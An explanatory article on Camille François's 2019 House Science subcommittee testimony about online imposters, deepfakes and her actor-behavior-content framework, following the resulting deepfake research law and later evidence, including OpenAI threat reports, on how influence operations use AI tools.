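# Camille François's 2019 testimony to the House Science Committee on online imposters and disinformation

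## What was the 2019 hearing, and what did Camille François bring to it?

On 26 September 2019, Camille François testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives about deceptive campaigns on social media. She was then chief innovation officer of Graphika, a company that uses machine learning to analyse online communities and social networks. The subcommittee held the hearing largely because of deepfakes, realistic fake videos that had begun to alarm Congress. François told members that the fake content usually matters less than who is behind a campaign and how they spread it, and that researchers lacked the data to study these campaigns properly.

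Disinformation is false or misleading material spread with intent to deceive, while misinformation is false material spread without that intent. An information operation, or influence operation, is an organised and usually covert campaign to manipulate what people believe or discuss online. Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text generated or altered by machine learning. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a person saying or doing something they did not; the word comes from a Reddit account that began posting face-swapped pornography in late 2017. Facebook uses "coordinated inauthentic behavior" to describe groups of accounts or pages that work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. A takedown is a platform's removal of a batch of accounts that belong to one operation.

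### The hearing and the fake congressman

Mikie Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat who had been a Russian policy officer in the Navy, chaired the Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology in 2019. In the committee's published transcript, *Online Imposters and Disinformation* (2020), she calls the hearing "the start of a conversation". She wanted members to learn how online deception works, what tools exist against it and where the next generation of bad actors is heading, so they could decide which research and education to fund.

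Sherrill described the problem fairly broadly, mentioning Russian troll farms, fake reviews on Amazon and people posing as political candidates. She said that disinformation and online imposture had become almost the same thing, because the typical deception now came from someone using a false identity. Most of the other members who made opening statements talked about video. Frank Lucas, the committee's senior Republican, warned that technology for making deepfakes was developing far faster than technology for detecting them. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a national strategy before the 2020 election.

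Sherrill said that an alleged deepfake of the president of Gabon had helped trigger a failed coup earlier that year. The Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2023) is more cautious. It says that the president's opponents claimed a video of him was a deepfake, but outside experts could not determine whether it was. If the video was genuine, the accusation caused the harm. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the three witnesses, told Sherrill that people would probably dismiss a real video as a deepfake before the first damaging deepfake of a politician appeared.

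Sherrill also showed the hearing a deepfake of Michael Waltz, a Florida Republican and Green Beret. She introduced it as a video he had sent because he could not attend. In it, Waltz appeared to warn about digital impostors, praise Sherrill and say she had persuaded him to cheer for the Navy football team against the Army. Sherrill then told the room that the video was fake. Waltz was present, and he ended his real remarks with "go Army, beat Navy". Beyer, whose face and voice had driven the performance, was also there. Both men had consented to the deepfake.

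Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Albany who made the video, explained how he did it. This kind of deepfake combines the expressions of one person, the source, with the face of another, the target. Beyer was the source, and his staff recorded him for the purpose. Lyu's team took nothing from the office of Waltz, the target; they searched the internet for about half an hour and found a suitable one-minute clip of him on YouTube. Their software trained neural networks on the two videos, extracted Beyer's facial expressions and generated a video of Waltz making them. The team used Beyer's unaltered audio and did not fake Waltz's voice. Training and production took about eight hours on a computer that cost about $3,000, and ran automatically once someone had set a few parameters.

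Lyu's written statement, *Online Imposters and Disinformation* (2019), describes the general method for replacing a face in a video. Software finds the face and locates landmarks such as the tips of the eyes and the contour of the face. It uses them to warp the face to a standard size and position. A neural network then synthesises a face with a different identity, and the software warps the result back to fit the angle of the head.

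Lyu stressed that he had not used a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, two neural networks improve by competing with each other, as a generator produces fakes and a discriminator tries to tell them from real examples. Around 2019, people were using GANs to make realistic faces of people who do not exist. The Waltz video relied instead on variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress an image into a short code and rebuild an image from it. Lyu concluded from this that Congress should regulate "the act instead of the tool", because a law about one method would miss the others.

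### The deepfake research bill

His advice was timely. The day before, the full committee had approved H.R. 4355, the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act, introduced by Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, and three colleagues, two of them Democrats. Members adopted amendments by Gonzalez, Beyer and Jennifer Wexton of Virginia by voice vote, according to the committee's record, *Full Committee Markup of H.R. 4373, H.R. 4372, and H.R. 4355*. Wexton said at the hearing that hers concerned teaching people to identify deepfakes.

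The House passed the bill, H.R. 4355, on 9 December 2019. In the debate, the committee's chairwoman, Eddie Bernice Johnson, cited the demonstration with the two congressmen as a reason to act (Congressional Record, 2019). The bill that became law was a Senate companion, S. 2904, which Senators Catherine Cortez Masto and Jerry Moran had introduced in November 2019. The Senate passed it on 18 November 2020, the House followed on 8 December, and it became Public Law 116-258 on 23 December 2020.

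The U.S. Congress, in the *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020), gave duties to two agencies:

- The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, must support competitively awarded work on manipulated or synthesised content. The Act offers examples: forensic tools, watermarks for generated media, studies of how people engage with such content, and research on how to educate the public.
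- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) must support research towards measurements and standards for examining what GANs and similar technologies produce. It must also consult industry and universities, and consider whether voluntary standards are feasible.

The directors of both agencies also had a year to report to Congress on research partnerships with private companies, including digital media companies, and to make any policy recommendations.

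The Act covers more than the GANs named in its title. According to its findings, other techniques may produce equally credible deepfakes. Its duties extend to other technologies that synthesise or manipulate content, so it would cover the Waltz video. The House text of December 2019 already had this wider wording, and it also listed the ethics of the technology as a research subject, a phrase missing from the enacted version.

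How much the Act changed is less clear. In *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020), the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation printed a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the Act would cost $6 million over 2020 to 2025, nearly all of it for ten extra staff at NIST. The budget office expected no significant cost at the NSF, which was already carrying out the required activities through existing grants. In April 2023 the Congressional Research Service described the Act's instructions to both agencies but gave spending figures only for a detection programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

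The Act dealt with content and with whether pictures and recordings are genuine, but it included nothing about networks of fake accounts and did not require platforms to share data with researchers.

### What the other two witnesses wanted

DARPA was paying for most of the work on combating deepfakes, and Lyu wanted the NSF to fund more civilian research. He proposed a new Emerging Technologies Directorate because the foundation's existing divisions were a poor fit. He also suggested ethics reviews for grants on dual-use technology (which has both harmful and beneficial uses), mandatory controls on releasing the software, and compulsory ethics training. He reasoned that free, easy tools let ordinary users make deepfakes, and that a state with more staff and computing power could build on the same code. Congress wrote none of these measures into the 2020 Act.

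Lyu also proposed adding "adversarial noise" to images and videos before they reach social media platforms. These tiny changes are invisible to viewers but confuse face-detection software. Anyone training a deepfake on such a video would then have to mark the face by hand in every frame, which at 25 frames a second means 1,500 frames for one minute of footage. Lyu told Beyer that he saw no way out of the contest between deepfake makers and detectors, because each new detector gives forgers something to beat, and he did not present this or any other method as a final answer.

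Farid made four requests in his written statement, *Online Imposters and Disinformation*. He asked funding agencies to spend at least as much on detecting fake content as on the computer vision and graphics research that makes it possible. He asked researchers to build in safeguards, and at the hearing he suggested holding back code and watermarking synthetic output. He also wanted the large technology companies to deploy tools against disinformation and enforce their existing rules, and he called for teaching the public how to judge information.

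Farid doubted that detection would be enough, because no forensic method could handle the variety of deepfakes at the scale of the internet. Facebook alone was receiving about a billion uploads a day. He therefore favoured what he called control-capture technology, in which camera software computes a digital signature at the moment of recording so that anyone can later check whether a copy has changed. He disclosed that he was a paid adviser to Truepic, which develops this technology. He also warned that end-to-end encryption, which prevents a platform from reading its users' messages, would make disinformation harder to understand and stop.

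Farid shared some of François's scepticism about deepfakes. Asked to rate from one to ten the chance of a convincing deepfake of a political candidate in the 2020 cycle, he chose five, partly to minimise his chances of being wrong and partly because "the cheap stuff still works". He and François also made some of the same demands of the platforms. But the other two witnesses directed most of their technical effort towards better ways to judge an individual image or video, while François focused on better ways to find the people and accounts behind a campaign, even when everything they posted was authentic.

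### François's position in 2019

That emphasis came from François's work at Graphika, where her team investigated live operations. In the week of the hearing, the team had published a report on a spam campaign in which Chinese accounts targeted protesters in Hong Kong. François was also an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society at Harvard.

The work that mattered most for her testimony concerned Russia. Graphika and the Oxford Internet Institute had spent seven months analysing non-public data for the Senate Intelligence Committee. Philip Howard, Bharath Ganesh, Dimitra Liotsiou, John Kelly and François published the resulting report in 2018 as *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018*. The IRA, or Internet Research Agency, is the company in St Petersburg that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election. Her testimony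 also refers often to the GRU, Russian military intelligence, which combined hacking and leaking with fake online personas. François had seen more of the evidence on 2016 than almost anyone outside the platforms and the government, but she still considered it incomplete, which led her to call for better access to data. Like Lyu and Farid, she also asked for public support for her own field.

### Four sources for one testimony

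François's evidence comes in four parts that overlap only in places.

François wrote the written statement, *Briefing for the United States House of Representatives Committee on Science* (François and Nimmo, 2019), with Ben Nimmo, who was Graphika's director of investigations and did not testify. They surveyed operations from at least 25 countries, traced the problem back to well before 2016, described how operators were adapting, and argued for data and for a properly supported research field. They discussed deepfakes in only one sentence, granting that such content attracts the most public attention but saying that its impact depends on how it spreads and who is hiding behind the campaign. They offered little specific advice on what platforms should do.

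The statement exists in two versions with nearly identical wording. The one with footnotes is better because it identifies the evidence and qualifies figures that the other version gives without warning. In one note, François and Nimmo caution that their figures for accounts and followers come from the platforms' voluntary announcements and so do not fully represent the scale of the problem.

In her five minutes of oral remarks, François kept the argument about data but changed some of the emphasis. She said the most sophisticated actors she had seen tended to use authentic content as a weapon against their targets. She spent longer on disinformation for hire, which the written statement mentions only briefly, and said it kept her awake at night. After members had seen how easy it was to make a deepfake, she invited them to find out how easy it was to buy a set of fake accounts. She ran out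 of time, and Sherrill told her the rest would have to come out in the questions.

Her answers to members' questions contain most of her spoken advice on policy, including what she wanted from the platforms, the case for using consumer protection law, and her views on deterring foreign governments. She also explained that different kinds of researchers need different kinds of data. She again spoke only briefly about deepfakes, telling Sherrill that an actor capable of making a convincing one would also be capable of running a convincing campaign of fake accounts to amplify it. The transcript has her asking the platforms for "clearer roles", but she probably said "clearer rules", since she went straight on to talk about rules and Farid soon repeated her phrase as "clear rules".

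The fourth part is a paper dated 20 September 2019, *Actors, Behaviors, Content: A Disinformation ABC*. François wrote it alone for a transatlantic working group on content moderation and freedom of expression, and attached it to her testimony. The paper sets out in full her ABC framework, which divides disinformation into manipulative actors, deceptive behavior and harmful content. The written statement covers the framework in a few lines, and François never mentioned it by name at the hearing. The paper also contains much of the advice to platforms and regulators that she and Nimmo left out of their statement.

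## How did she say online manipulation works, and where do deepfakes fit?

François wrote *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019), her ABC paper, for regulators who, in her view, paid too much attention to one part of the problem. In it, she divided online deception into manipulative actors (A), deceptive behavior (B) and harmful content (C). A single campaign often combines them, but she thought each needed its own kind of expertise. She also noticed that different groups focused on different parts. The American public argued about actors and wanted to know which accounts were Russian trolls, technology companies policed behavior, and governments worried about what people should be allowed to post.

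"A" covers people and organisations that knowingly run covert campaigns and hide who they are and what they want. One of her examples is Guccifer 2.0, a supposed hacker whom the GRU invented and used to approach WikiLeaks and the press. Finding such actors is a job for cybersecurity, especially threat intelligence, which tracks known adversaries and their habits. A platform can act solely on who controls an account, as Facebook did in April 2018 when it removed pages and accounts because the Internet Research Agency ran them. François did not want platforms to ban anonymity, because a ban would silence vulnerable people and do little to stop a well-funded intelligence service.

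"B" covers techniques that let a few people appear to have the impact of a much larger, genuine campaign, such as bot networks, troll farms and paid engagement. They fall under "B" whether or not the message is true. When Beyer asked whether there were any good bots, François mentioned one that tweets every Wikipedia edit made from Congress's network. But she saw no good use for an army of bots that exaggerates how many people support something. The methods for detecting this behavior are similar to those for detecting spam, and she thought consumer protection law might be the best way to regulate it.

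"C" covers the posts themselves, which content moderation deals with. It includes health misinformation, hate speech that troll farms amplify, and manipulated media. François put deepfakes in this category, along with "cheap fakes", which people make with ordinary editing tools.

She said regulators exaggerated the role of content because everyone can see it. Any user can read a post and judge it, but an outsider can rarely tell who runs an account or spot a pattern across hundreds of them. Governments can also do harm most easily when they regulate content. Legislators struggle to define terms such as "hate speech" and "violent extremism", and human rights law protects much of the speech they would like to remove.

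### The Columbia Chemical hoax

In her paper, François describes a case from 11 September 2014. Twitter accounts with no obvious connection to each other reported a chemical accident and toxic fumes in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana. The people behind the accounts uploaded videos of the supposed accident, contacted officials and journalists, and sent people to a dedicated website, columbiachemical.com. Their messages told residents to take shelter.

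Investigators worked through the letters in reverse order. Officials soon realised that the images and warnings were false, which settled the question of content (C). Investigators later found that the accounts had worked together to imitate a spreading local panic, which was the deceptive behaviour (B). Identifying the actor (A) took longest. The journalist Adrian Chen published the first public account of the campaign in 2015, and the platforms and the US government took a few more years to confirm that the Internet Research Agency had run it. Debunking the accident was enough to calm Louisiana, but it could not have shown that a Russian company was practising on Americans two years before a presidential election.

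In her other worked example, Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019 because the people running them had coordinated and used fake accounts. Later analysis found hate speech in the material, along with Photoshopped pictures of politicians in wheelchairs that cast doubt on their health. Because Facebook acted on the operators' behavior, it did not have to judge the content or decide whether each picture was a lie or a joke.

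### Real material and rented crowds

François said at the hearing that sophisticated actors often weaponise authentic material. This fits the GRU best, since it stole real documents and leaked them through invented people. François and Nimmo themselves described an exception, a suspected Russian intelligence operation exposed in June 2019. It posted forged documents through hundreds of blogs and social media accounts and abandoned most of the accounts after one post.

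She also told members that "it's not often the payload that matters", and pointed them to the delivery system and the target. In her written statement, she said the target may be a protest community, an influential political group or one journalist who passes a story on without knowing its source. She and Nimmo therefore distrusted follower counts. The operations Facebook took down over the previous two years ranged from one with fewer than 1,000 followers to one with more than 13 million.

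Commercial companies in the United Arab Emirates and Egypt ran the operation that had 13 million followers. This somewhat supports François's concern about disinformation for hire. She told the subcommittee that domestic political actors were also increasingly drawn to rented troll farms and bot networks and were using them on American audiences.

François told Sherrill that anyone able to make a convincing deepfake could fake its amplification too. This is plausible for an intelligence service, but less obvious for the person who worried Gonzalez, the sponsor of the deepfake research bill, who described "just a random person somewhere in society" with the right software. The Waltz video had just shown how little equipment it takes to make a deepfake. Such a person has no troll farm, but could rent one through the market for hired campaigns that François described.

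Farid reached a similar ranking through different reasoning. As an example of simple methods that still worked, he cited the Macedonian teenagers who produced much of the disinformation of 2016. He also cited an altered video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, which he said everyone knew was fake and which Facebook left up anyway. But he expected deepfakes to become "the new front" once platforms got ahead of the simple methods. In his written statement, he called deepfakes a dangerous addition to an already volatile online world.

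His other prediction, that people would dismiss real videos as deepfakes, is harder to fit into the ABC framework. A politician who calls a genuine recording fake needs no forged content or fake accounts, only a public that knows convincing fakes exist. François did not discuss this at the hearing, and her argument that delivery matters more than payload doesn't address it. Her ranking also concerns organised campaigns, so it has little bearing on fraud or fake pornography, where a deepfake can seriously harm one person without reaching a large audience.

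### Distribution, degree and effect

Researchers soon proposed extra letters. In April 2020, Alexandre Alaphilippe, who runs the investigative group EU DisinfoLab, added a D for distribution in *Adding a 'D' to the ABC disinformation framework*, published by Brookings. He thought the original letters covered what manipulators do but not how platforms are built. Recommendation algorithms, advertising systems and encrypted messaging influence who uses a service and how far their material spreads. His organisation had found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm promoted pages posting disinformation from a French white supremacist group, and helped the group reach nearly half a million followers.

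François's B already covered some of this. In her paper, she names "algorithmic reinforcement" as a core concern and warns that manipulators may be able to trick recommendation systems into promoting their campaigns. But she treats the algorithm mainly as something bad actors exploit. Alaphilippe's D also covers a platform that promotes a falsehood because people click on it, with no bots or fake accounts involved. A regulator who used only B could remove every fake account without addressing that problem.

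James Pamment, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed "degree" as the D instead, and "effect" as a fifth letter, in *The EU's Role in Fighting Disinformation* (2020), a paper commissioned by the EU's diplomatic service. Degree covers who the audience is, which platforms carry the material, whether it is going viral and whether it belongs to a longer campaign. Effect covers the harm it threatens, for instance to public health, an election or national security.

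The two letters Pamment adds, for degree and effect, cover things that François's B, for behavior, does not. Behavior is how an operator tries to manufacture reach, while degree is how much reach the operator got. An operation with thousands of bots and no readers scores high on behavior and low on degree, as many of the campaigns that have used AI do. Effect is much harder to establish, since a count of views cannot show whether anyone changed their mind or their vote. Pamment also keeps deepfakes under content, as an extra sign of risk, and accepts that truthful information can serve an influence operation if someone leaks it at the right moment.

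### The Fake Face Swarm

A first test of François's view came on 20 December 2019, three months after the hearing, when Facebook removed a network promoting The BL ("Beauty of Life"), a US-based media outlet that published pro-Trump material. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US*, Facebook's head of security policy, Nathaniel Gleicher (2019), linked the network to the American media organisation Epoch Media Group and to people in Vietnam working for Epoch. The network had 610 Facebook accounts, 89 pages, 156 groups and 72 Instagram accounts.

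Some of the accounts had profile photographs of people who did not exist. *#OperationFFS* (2019), a report from Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab by Nimmo, Eib and colleagues, analysed part of the network (FFS stands for "Fake Face Swarm"). DFRLab (2019) called it the first large-scale use of AI-generated faces known to the researchers and counted dozens of accounts that had them. Wired's *Facebook Removes Accounts With AI-Generated Profile Photos* (2019) puts the number of images probably made by GANs at 18. The researchers looked for mistakes that GANs tended to make, such as smeared backgrounds or glasses with mismatched sides. Specialists in Naples examined the picture of one group administrator, "Alfonzo Macias", and were 99.9% certain that a GAN had made it.

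Apart from the faces, which made headlines, the operation was fairly ordinary. Its operators created some accounts in batches, minutes apart, and used a commercial scheduling tool to post automatically. Other accounts used photographs taken from elsewhere online, sometimes showing a person visibly of a different sex from the supposed owner. In some groups every administrator was fake. Snopes (2019) had already identified hundreds of the network's fake accounts in November, and on 13 December it challenged Facebook to explain why it had not acted. When Facebook did act, Gleicher said the reason was how the accounts behaved, not what they had posted.

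The network's pages had about 55 million followers, the vast majority outside the United States. The people behind it had spent just under $9.5 million on Facebook and Instagram advertising, including advertising by both real and fake accounts in the network. Nobody can say how many followers came from the adverts, the fake accounts or genuine interest, but it seems unlikely that a few dozen synthetic portraits accounted for much of the audience.

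The case supports François's ranking but also shows a weakness in how she classified synthetic media. She placed it under content, yet The BL's operators used synthetic portraits to help fake accounts pass as real people. That use belongs under behavior, since the portraits carried no message.

This use spread quickly. In September 2020 Graphika reported the first known use of AI-generated portraits by accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency. The accounts promoted Peace Data, a supposedly independent news site that also published real writers who apparently did not know who they were working for. By December 2022 more than two-thirds of the influence operations that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had removed that year used GAN portraits, according to OPB's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* (2022). Nimmo, who by then led threat intelligence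 at Meta, said operators liked these portraits because downloading a face is easier than stealing a photograph, and there is no real person to complain.

### What language models have changed

Nimmo has since moved to OpenAI, where he is principal investigator on the intelligence and investigations team. The company's threat reports are the most detailed public evidence on how influence operations use language models. They are not a neutral test of the 2019 testimony, because Nimmo co-wrote it and now helps produce the reports, and because OpenAI has a commercial interest in finding that its products make little difference. The reports are still useful because they include examples and numbers that others can check.

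By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks in about 20 months. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) listed "building AI into existing workflows" as a trend. Nimmo told WPTV, a Florida television station, that the operators had "new tools to do the same old job". For example, a Chinese influence operation might use AI to generate social media posts that it once would have written by hand.

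OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, gives one of its main findings the heading "Actor, behavior, content". It describes a content farm linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X. A user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

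This probably illustrates François's point about delivery best, because the same model wrote both tweets for the same person at the same time. But the example includes only six tweets, and their wording differed. Nobody posted a human-written version, so it also can't show whether AI text does better or worse than human text.

OpenAI's other 2026 cases support the same conclusion. In June, its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two Chinese campaigns. One blamed data centres for high electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy.

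| Operation | What the operators used ChatGPT for | Reach that OpenAI found | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trolling Stone", Argentina | Articles and comments defending an alleged Russian cult leader | A few hundred followers per page and single-digit engagement, but some articles ran in regional news outlets | February 2026 |
| "No Bell", Africa, probably Russian | Posts, and commentary for news websites | About 3,000 followers on one page and almost none on three others, but news sites published its articles | February 2026 |
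| Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister | Editing a progress report | Single-digit views on YouTube and at most 108 for a meme on Pixiv, an art site | February 2026 |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs", Chinese | Comments, images and cartoons in bulk | Little authentic engagement | June 2026 |

The two operations that did best reached readers because editors at existing news outlets accepted their AI-written articles. Many of the "No Bell" articles carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he existed, and traced his photograph to the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

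The campaign against Takaichi is the best evidence that a language model is not essential. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan it in October 2025, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report, so the campaign had apparently gone ahead. Other reports from this user described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics, some of which needed fabricated content. In 2023, for instance, operators spread a false obituary and pictures of a gravestone to convince people that the dissident Jie Lijian had died.

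The data centre campaign, by contrast, fits François's remark about authentic material. Its accounts posted links to legitimate news stories about electricity prices, a real public concern, and added comments while posing as Americans who didn't exist.

AI has changed behavior, the B in François's ABC framework, as well as content, though mostly by making old behavior easier. The people running the data centre campaign asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. They also used it to edit plans for building believable personas, keeping backup accounts and hiding from Facebook that their accounts worked together. In the Argentine operation, some users generated articles with AI and others generated comments about them, and each fake account had instructions to post 20 times a day.

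Automated conversation could be a bigger change, because a troll farm's staff can only talk to so many people. The clearest example in OpenAI's reports is a scam network in Cambodia that advertised a fake dating agency to Indonesian men and had an AI chatbot pose as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot passed the men to Telegram, where human workers and automated software continued the conversation. The scammers' own messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, although OpenAI could not verify this. Nothing obvious prevents an influence operation from copying the method.

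The effect on cost is less certain. OpenAI does not compare what any operation spent before and after it adopted AI, and cheaper writing may not save much if writing was never the main expense. The Rybar user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, with local agents and large public events. Other prompts discussed campaigns in particular African countries, and the most ambitious project was estimated to cost up to $600,000 a year. These were sales pitches, and OpenAI found no sign on the ground that anyone had carried them out, but they suggest that the market François described in 2019 still exists. The Argentine operation also involved a for-hire actor in Pakistan, and the people behind the data centre campaign probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

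OpenAI sees only part of this activity, because operators use several companies' models. The "No Bell" user also tried Google's Gemini, and the Chinese police-linked user described running DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese models, on local machines. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that OpenAI had disrupted an actor that Anthropic had also flagged, and that a Russian influence operation had used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be for another company's video model. A persuasive fake video could therefore come from a tool that OpenAI cannot monitor, so OpenAI's reports are better evidence about text than about deepfakes.

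One case in the February report does involve deepfake software, but it wasn't an attempt at mass persuasion. Users probably based in China posed as a consulting firm and drafted emails inviting American officials and policy analysts to video calls. One of them also asked ChatGPT how to install FaceFusion, a face-swapping program, and specifically wanted its live mode. OpenAI found no evidence that any target replied.

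## Why did she say researchers needed the platforms' data, and have they got it?

In 2019, the platforms controlled almost everything the public knew about influence operations, just as OpenAI chooses what goes into its threat reports. For their written statement, François and Nimmo added up what Facebook, Twitter and Google had announced. François gave members one more figure at the hearing, which is the last in this table.

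| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| At least 25 countries | Places where operations removed by the three companies had originated, most without a direct link to a state |
| 25,084 accounts | Twitter accounts tied to operations in ten countries, published since October 2018 |
| Over 65 million tweets | Posts in Twitter's public archive of information operations, covering more than five years |
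| 12,085 accounts, pages and groups | What Facebook had removed from its own site and Instagram over two years for coordinated inauthentic behavior |
| Just over 40 million followers | Accounts that followed at least one of those 12,085 |
| More than 70 countries | Countries that used "computational propaganda" to manipulate opinion online |

Gonzalez credited François with the 70-country figure, but she told him it came from a report the Oxford Internet Institute had published that day. That figure doesn't contradict the figure of 25, because Oxford counted countries that used these techniques, while François and Nimmo counted the origins of operations that three companies had caught.

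The other totals all depend on what the companies chose to disclose, and a single disclosure can change the follower count a lot. One operation, run from the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, made up about a third of the 40 million followers. Facebook's removal of The BL's network that December, with about 55 million followers, alone more than doubled the total.

François didn't want committee members to dwell on the size of the operations. She called them a needle in a haystack and said "the danger of this particular needle is its sharpness".

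### Do influence operations work?

François was more careful about impact in her spoken testimony than in her written statement. She told the subcommittee that impact "remains very difficult to rigorously quantify". She also called it difficult to quantify in the written statement, but then wrote that the growth in operations since 2016, and in the range of people running them, "should be ample evidence of the effectiveness of these methods".

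The growth in operations doesn't prove that they work. It shows that buyers expect results, or that operations are cheap enough to be worth a try. Companies that sell campaigns also have an obvious reason to tell clients that the campaigns work. Some of the growth came from closer monitoring. François told Waltz that part of the increase was "simply just a reckoning", since Iran had been targeting Americans on social media in 2013, when nobody was watching for it.

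*The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*, which she later wrote with douek (François and douek, 2021), gives a good reason not to read much into such counts. A platform can class the same campaign as an information operation and describe it in detail, or class it as spam and add it to a large total. Nobody outside the company knows how many campaigns exist, so more disclosures need not mean more activity. Some operators also want publicity. Around the 2018 midterms, the Internet Research Agency published a manifesto telling Americans that it controlled the voting and counting systems.

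*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of the impact of the agency's work in 2016. It used a survey of 1,496 Americans, whom the polling company YouGov interviewed three times between April and the end of October 2016 and again after the election to ask how they had voted. Respondents had agreed to share their Twitter account details, so the researchers could collect about 1.2 billion posts from the accounts respondents followed. They searched these for posts by accounts that Twitter had since identified as part of foreign campaigns.

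Eady and colleagues estimated that Russian posts could have reached 32 million American Twitter users in the eight months before the election. But 1% of survey respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure. In the final month, the average respondent's timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who probably supported Donald Trump already.

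The researchers compared each person's answers at the start and end of the campaign. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's views on eight policy issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted. They estimated that exposure lowered the vote for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

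This is good evidence against a large effect, but it leaves room for a small one. The top of that interval is about the same as Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, although Hillary Clinton would have needed to win several states to change the result. There are other limits:

- A timeline shows what someone could have seen, not what they read.
- Nobody assigned the exposure at random, so the study cannot establish cause.
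- The researchers had to trust Twitter's list of Russian accounts. Twitter had already corrected an earlier list after deciding that 228 of the accounts were probably Venezuelan.
- The study leaves out Facebook, Instagram and the GRU's hacked emails.

Eady and colleagues also suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded. If so, exaggerating the campaign's impact helps its operators.

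Later evidence is mixed, but much of it also suggests weak effects. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta says that evidence of effort doesn't show that a campaign had an impact. She recalls six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 US midterms, which she had analysed at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse. Of their 705,864 tweets, 84% received no likes, though one of the Iranian networks did get some attention.

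*Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of TikTok and American views of China, found that Chinese state media made people feel less warmly towards China, although the researchers had expected the opposite. State media doesn't hide behind fake accounts, so this is weak evidence about covert campaigns. The study also cites a field experiment in which TikTok influencers substantially changed attitudes towards American politics, which is a reason not to assume that social media never persuades anyone.

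None of this work tests the kind of impact that worried François most. A survey of ordinary users would miss a campaign aimed at a single journalist, who then put a stolen document on the front page. To study that, researchers would need data that the platforms had not released.

### What was missing from the record

François used the Russian campaign of 2016 to show how little data researchers had. It was the best-documented operation in the world, yet she and Nimmo wrote that "our confidence in the completeness of this picture is false" and named three gaps in the record.

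Platforms had released a great deal about the Internet Research Agency's public posts but "little to nothing" about the GRU's campaigns. François and Nimmo considered the GRU the greater threat because it had more money, was more persistent and could hack its targets. In November 2019, Stanford researchers filled in some of the missing information about the GRU, using data that Facebook had given to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Platforms released even less about operations against other countries. François and douek note that a Russian operation used very similar methods against the 2017 French election, but no platform ever published detailed information about it, so French researchers had no detailed example to study before their next presidential election.

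Russian operators sent private messages to activists, campaign staff and journalists to win their trust and feed them material. No public data showed how often this happened or how the conversations went, so nobody could use the conversations to train future targets. This gap is probably the hardest to close, because the messages also contain the words of real people who did nothing wrong. Twitter's archive includes profiles, posts, images and videos, but no private messages.

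The Russian accounts often posted inflammatory or hateful material. Moderators may have deleted some of it under ordinary rules, long before anyone knew who had written it. If so, the surviving record makes the campaign look milder than it was. Twitter's datasets did not solve this problem because they leave out deleted posts, according to X (formerly Twitter).

François pointed out another gap when Beyer asked about research funding. Farid had just told members that YouTube's recommendations led people down a "rabbit hole" of conspiracy videos, and that his team had studied such videos for over a year. François agreed that algorithms were affecting society, but said there was very little serious research on the question. People were relying on leaving a computer running and watching what YouTube suggested. She was perhaps too quick to accept the conclusion, since she thought the evidence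 was thin.

In 2025, Liu, Hu and colleagues tested the idea in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a video site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and changed how politically slanted the recommendations were. *Foreign influencer operations* describes the effects on policy attitudes as relatively limited. The experiments measured short-term exposure, so they don't show how years of such recommendations affect the small number of people who watch the most, but YouTube's own records could help researchers study this.

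### The access system she wanted

When Gonzalez asked François to discuss data sharing in detail, she first said that different researchers need different data. Academics studying how technology affects society need large amounts of data about ordinary users. Cybersecurity investigators need forensic detail about a particular campaign to build tools that detect the next one. Her written statement adds a third group, human rights investigators. François thought any system for sharing data should start from these differences.

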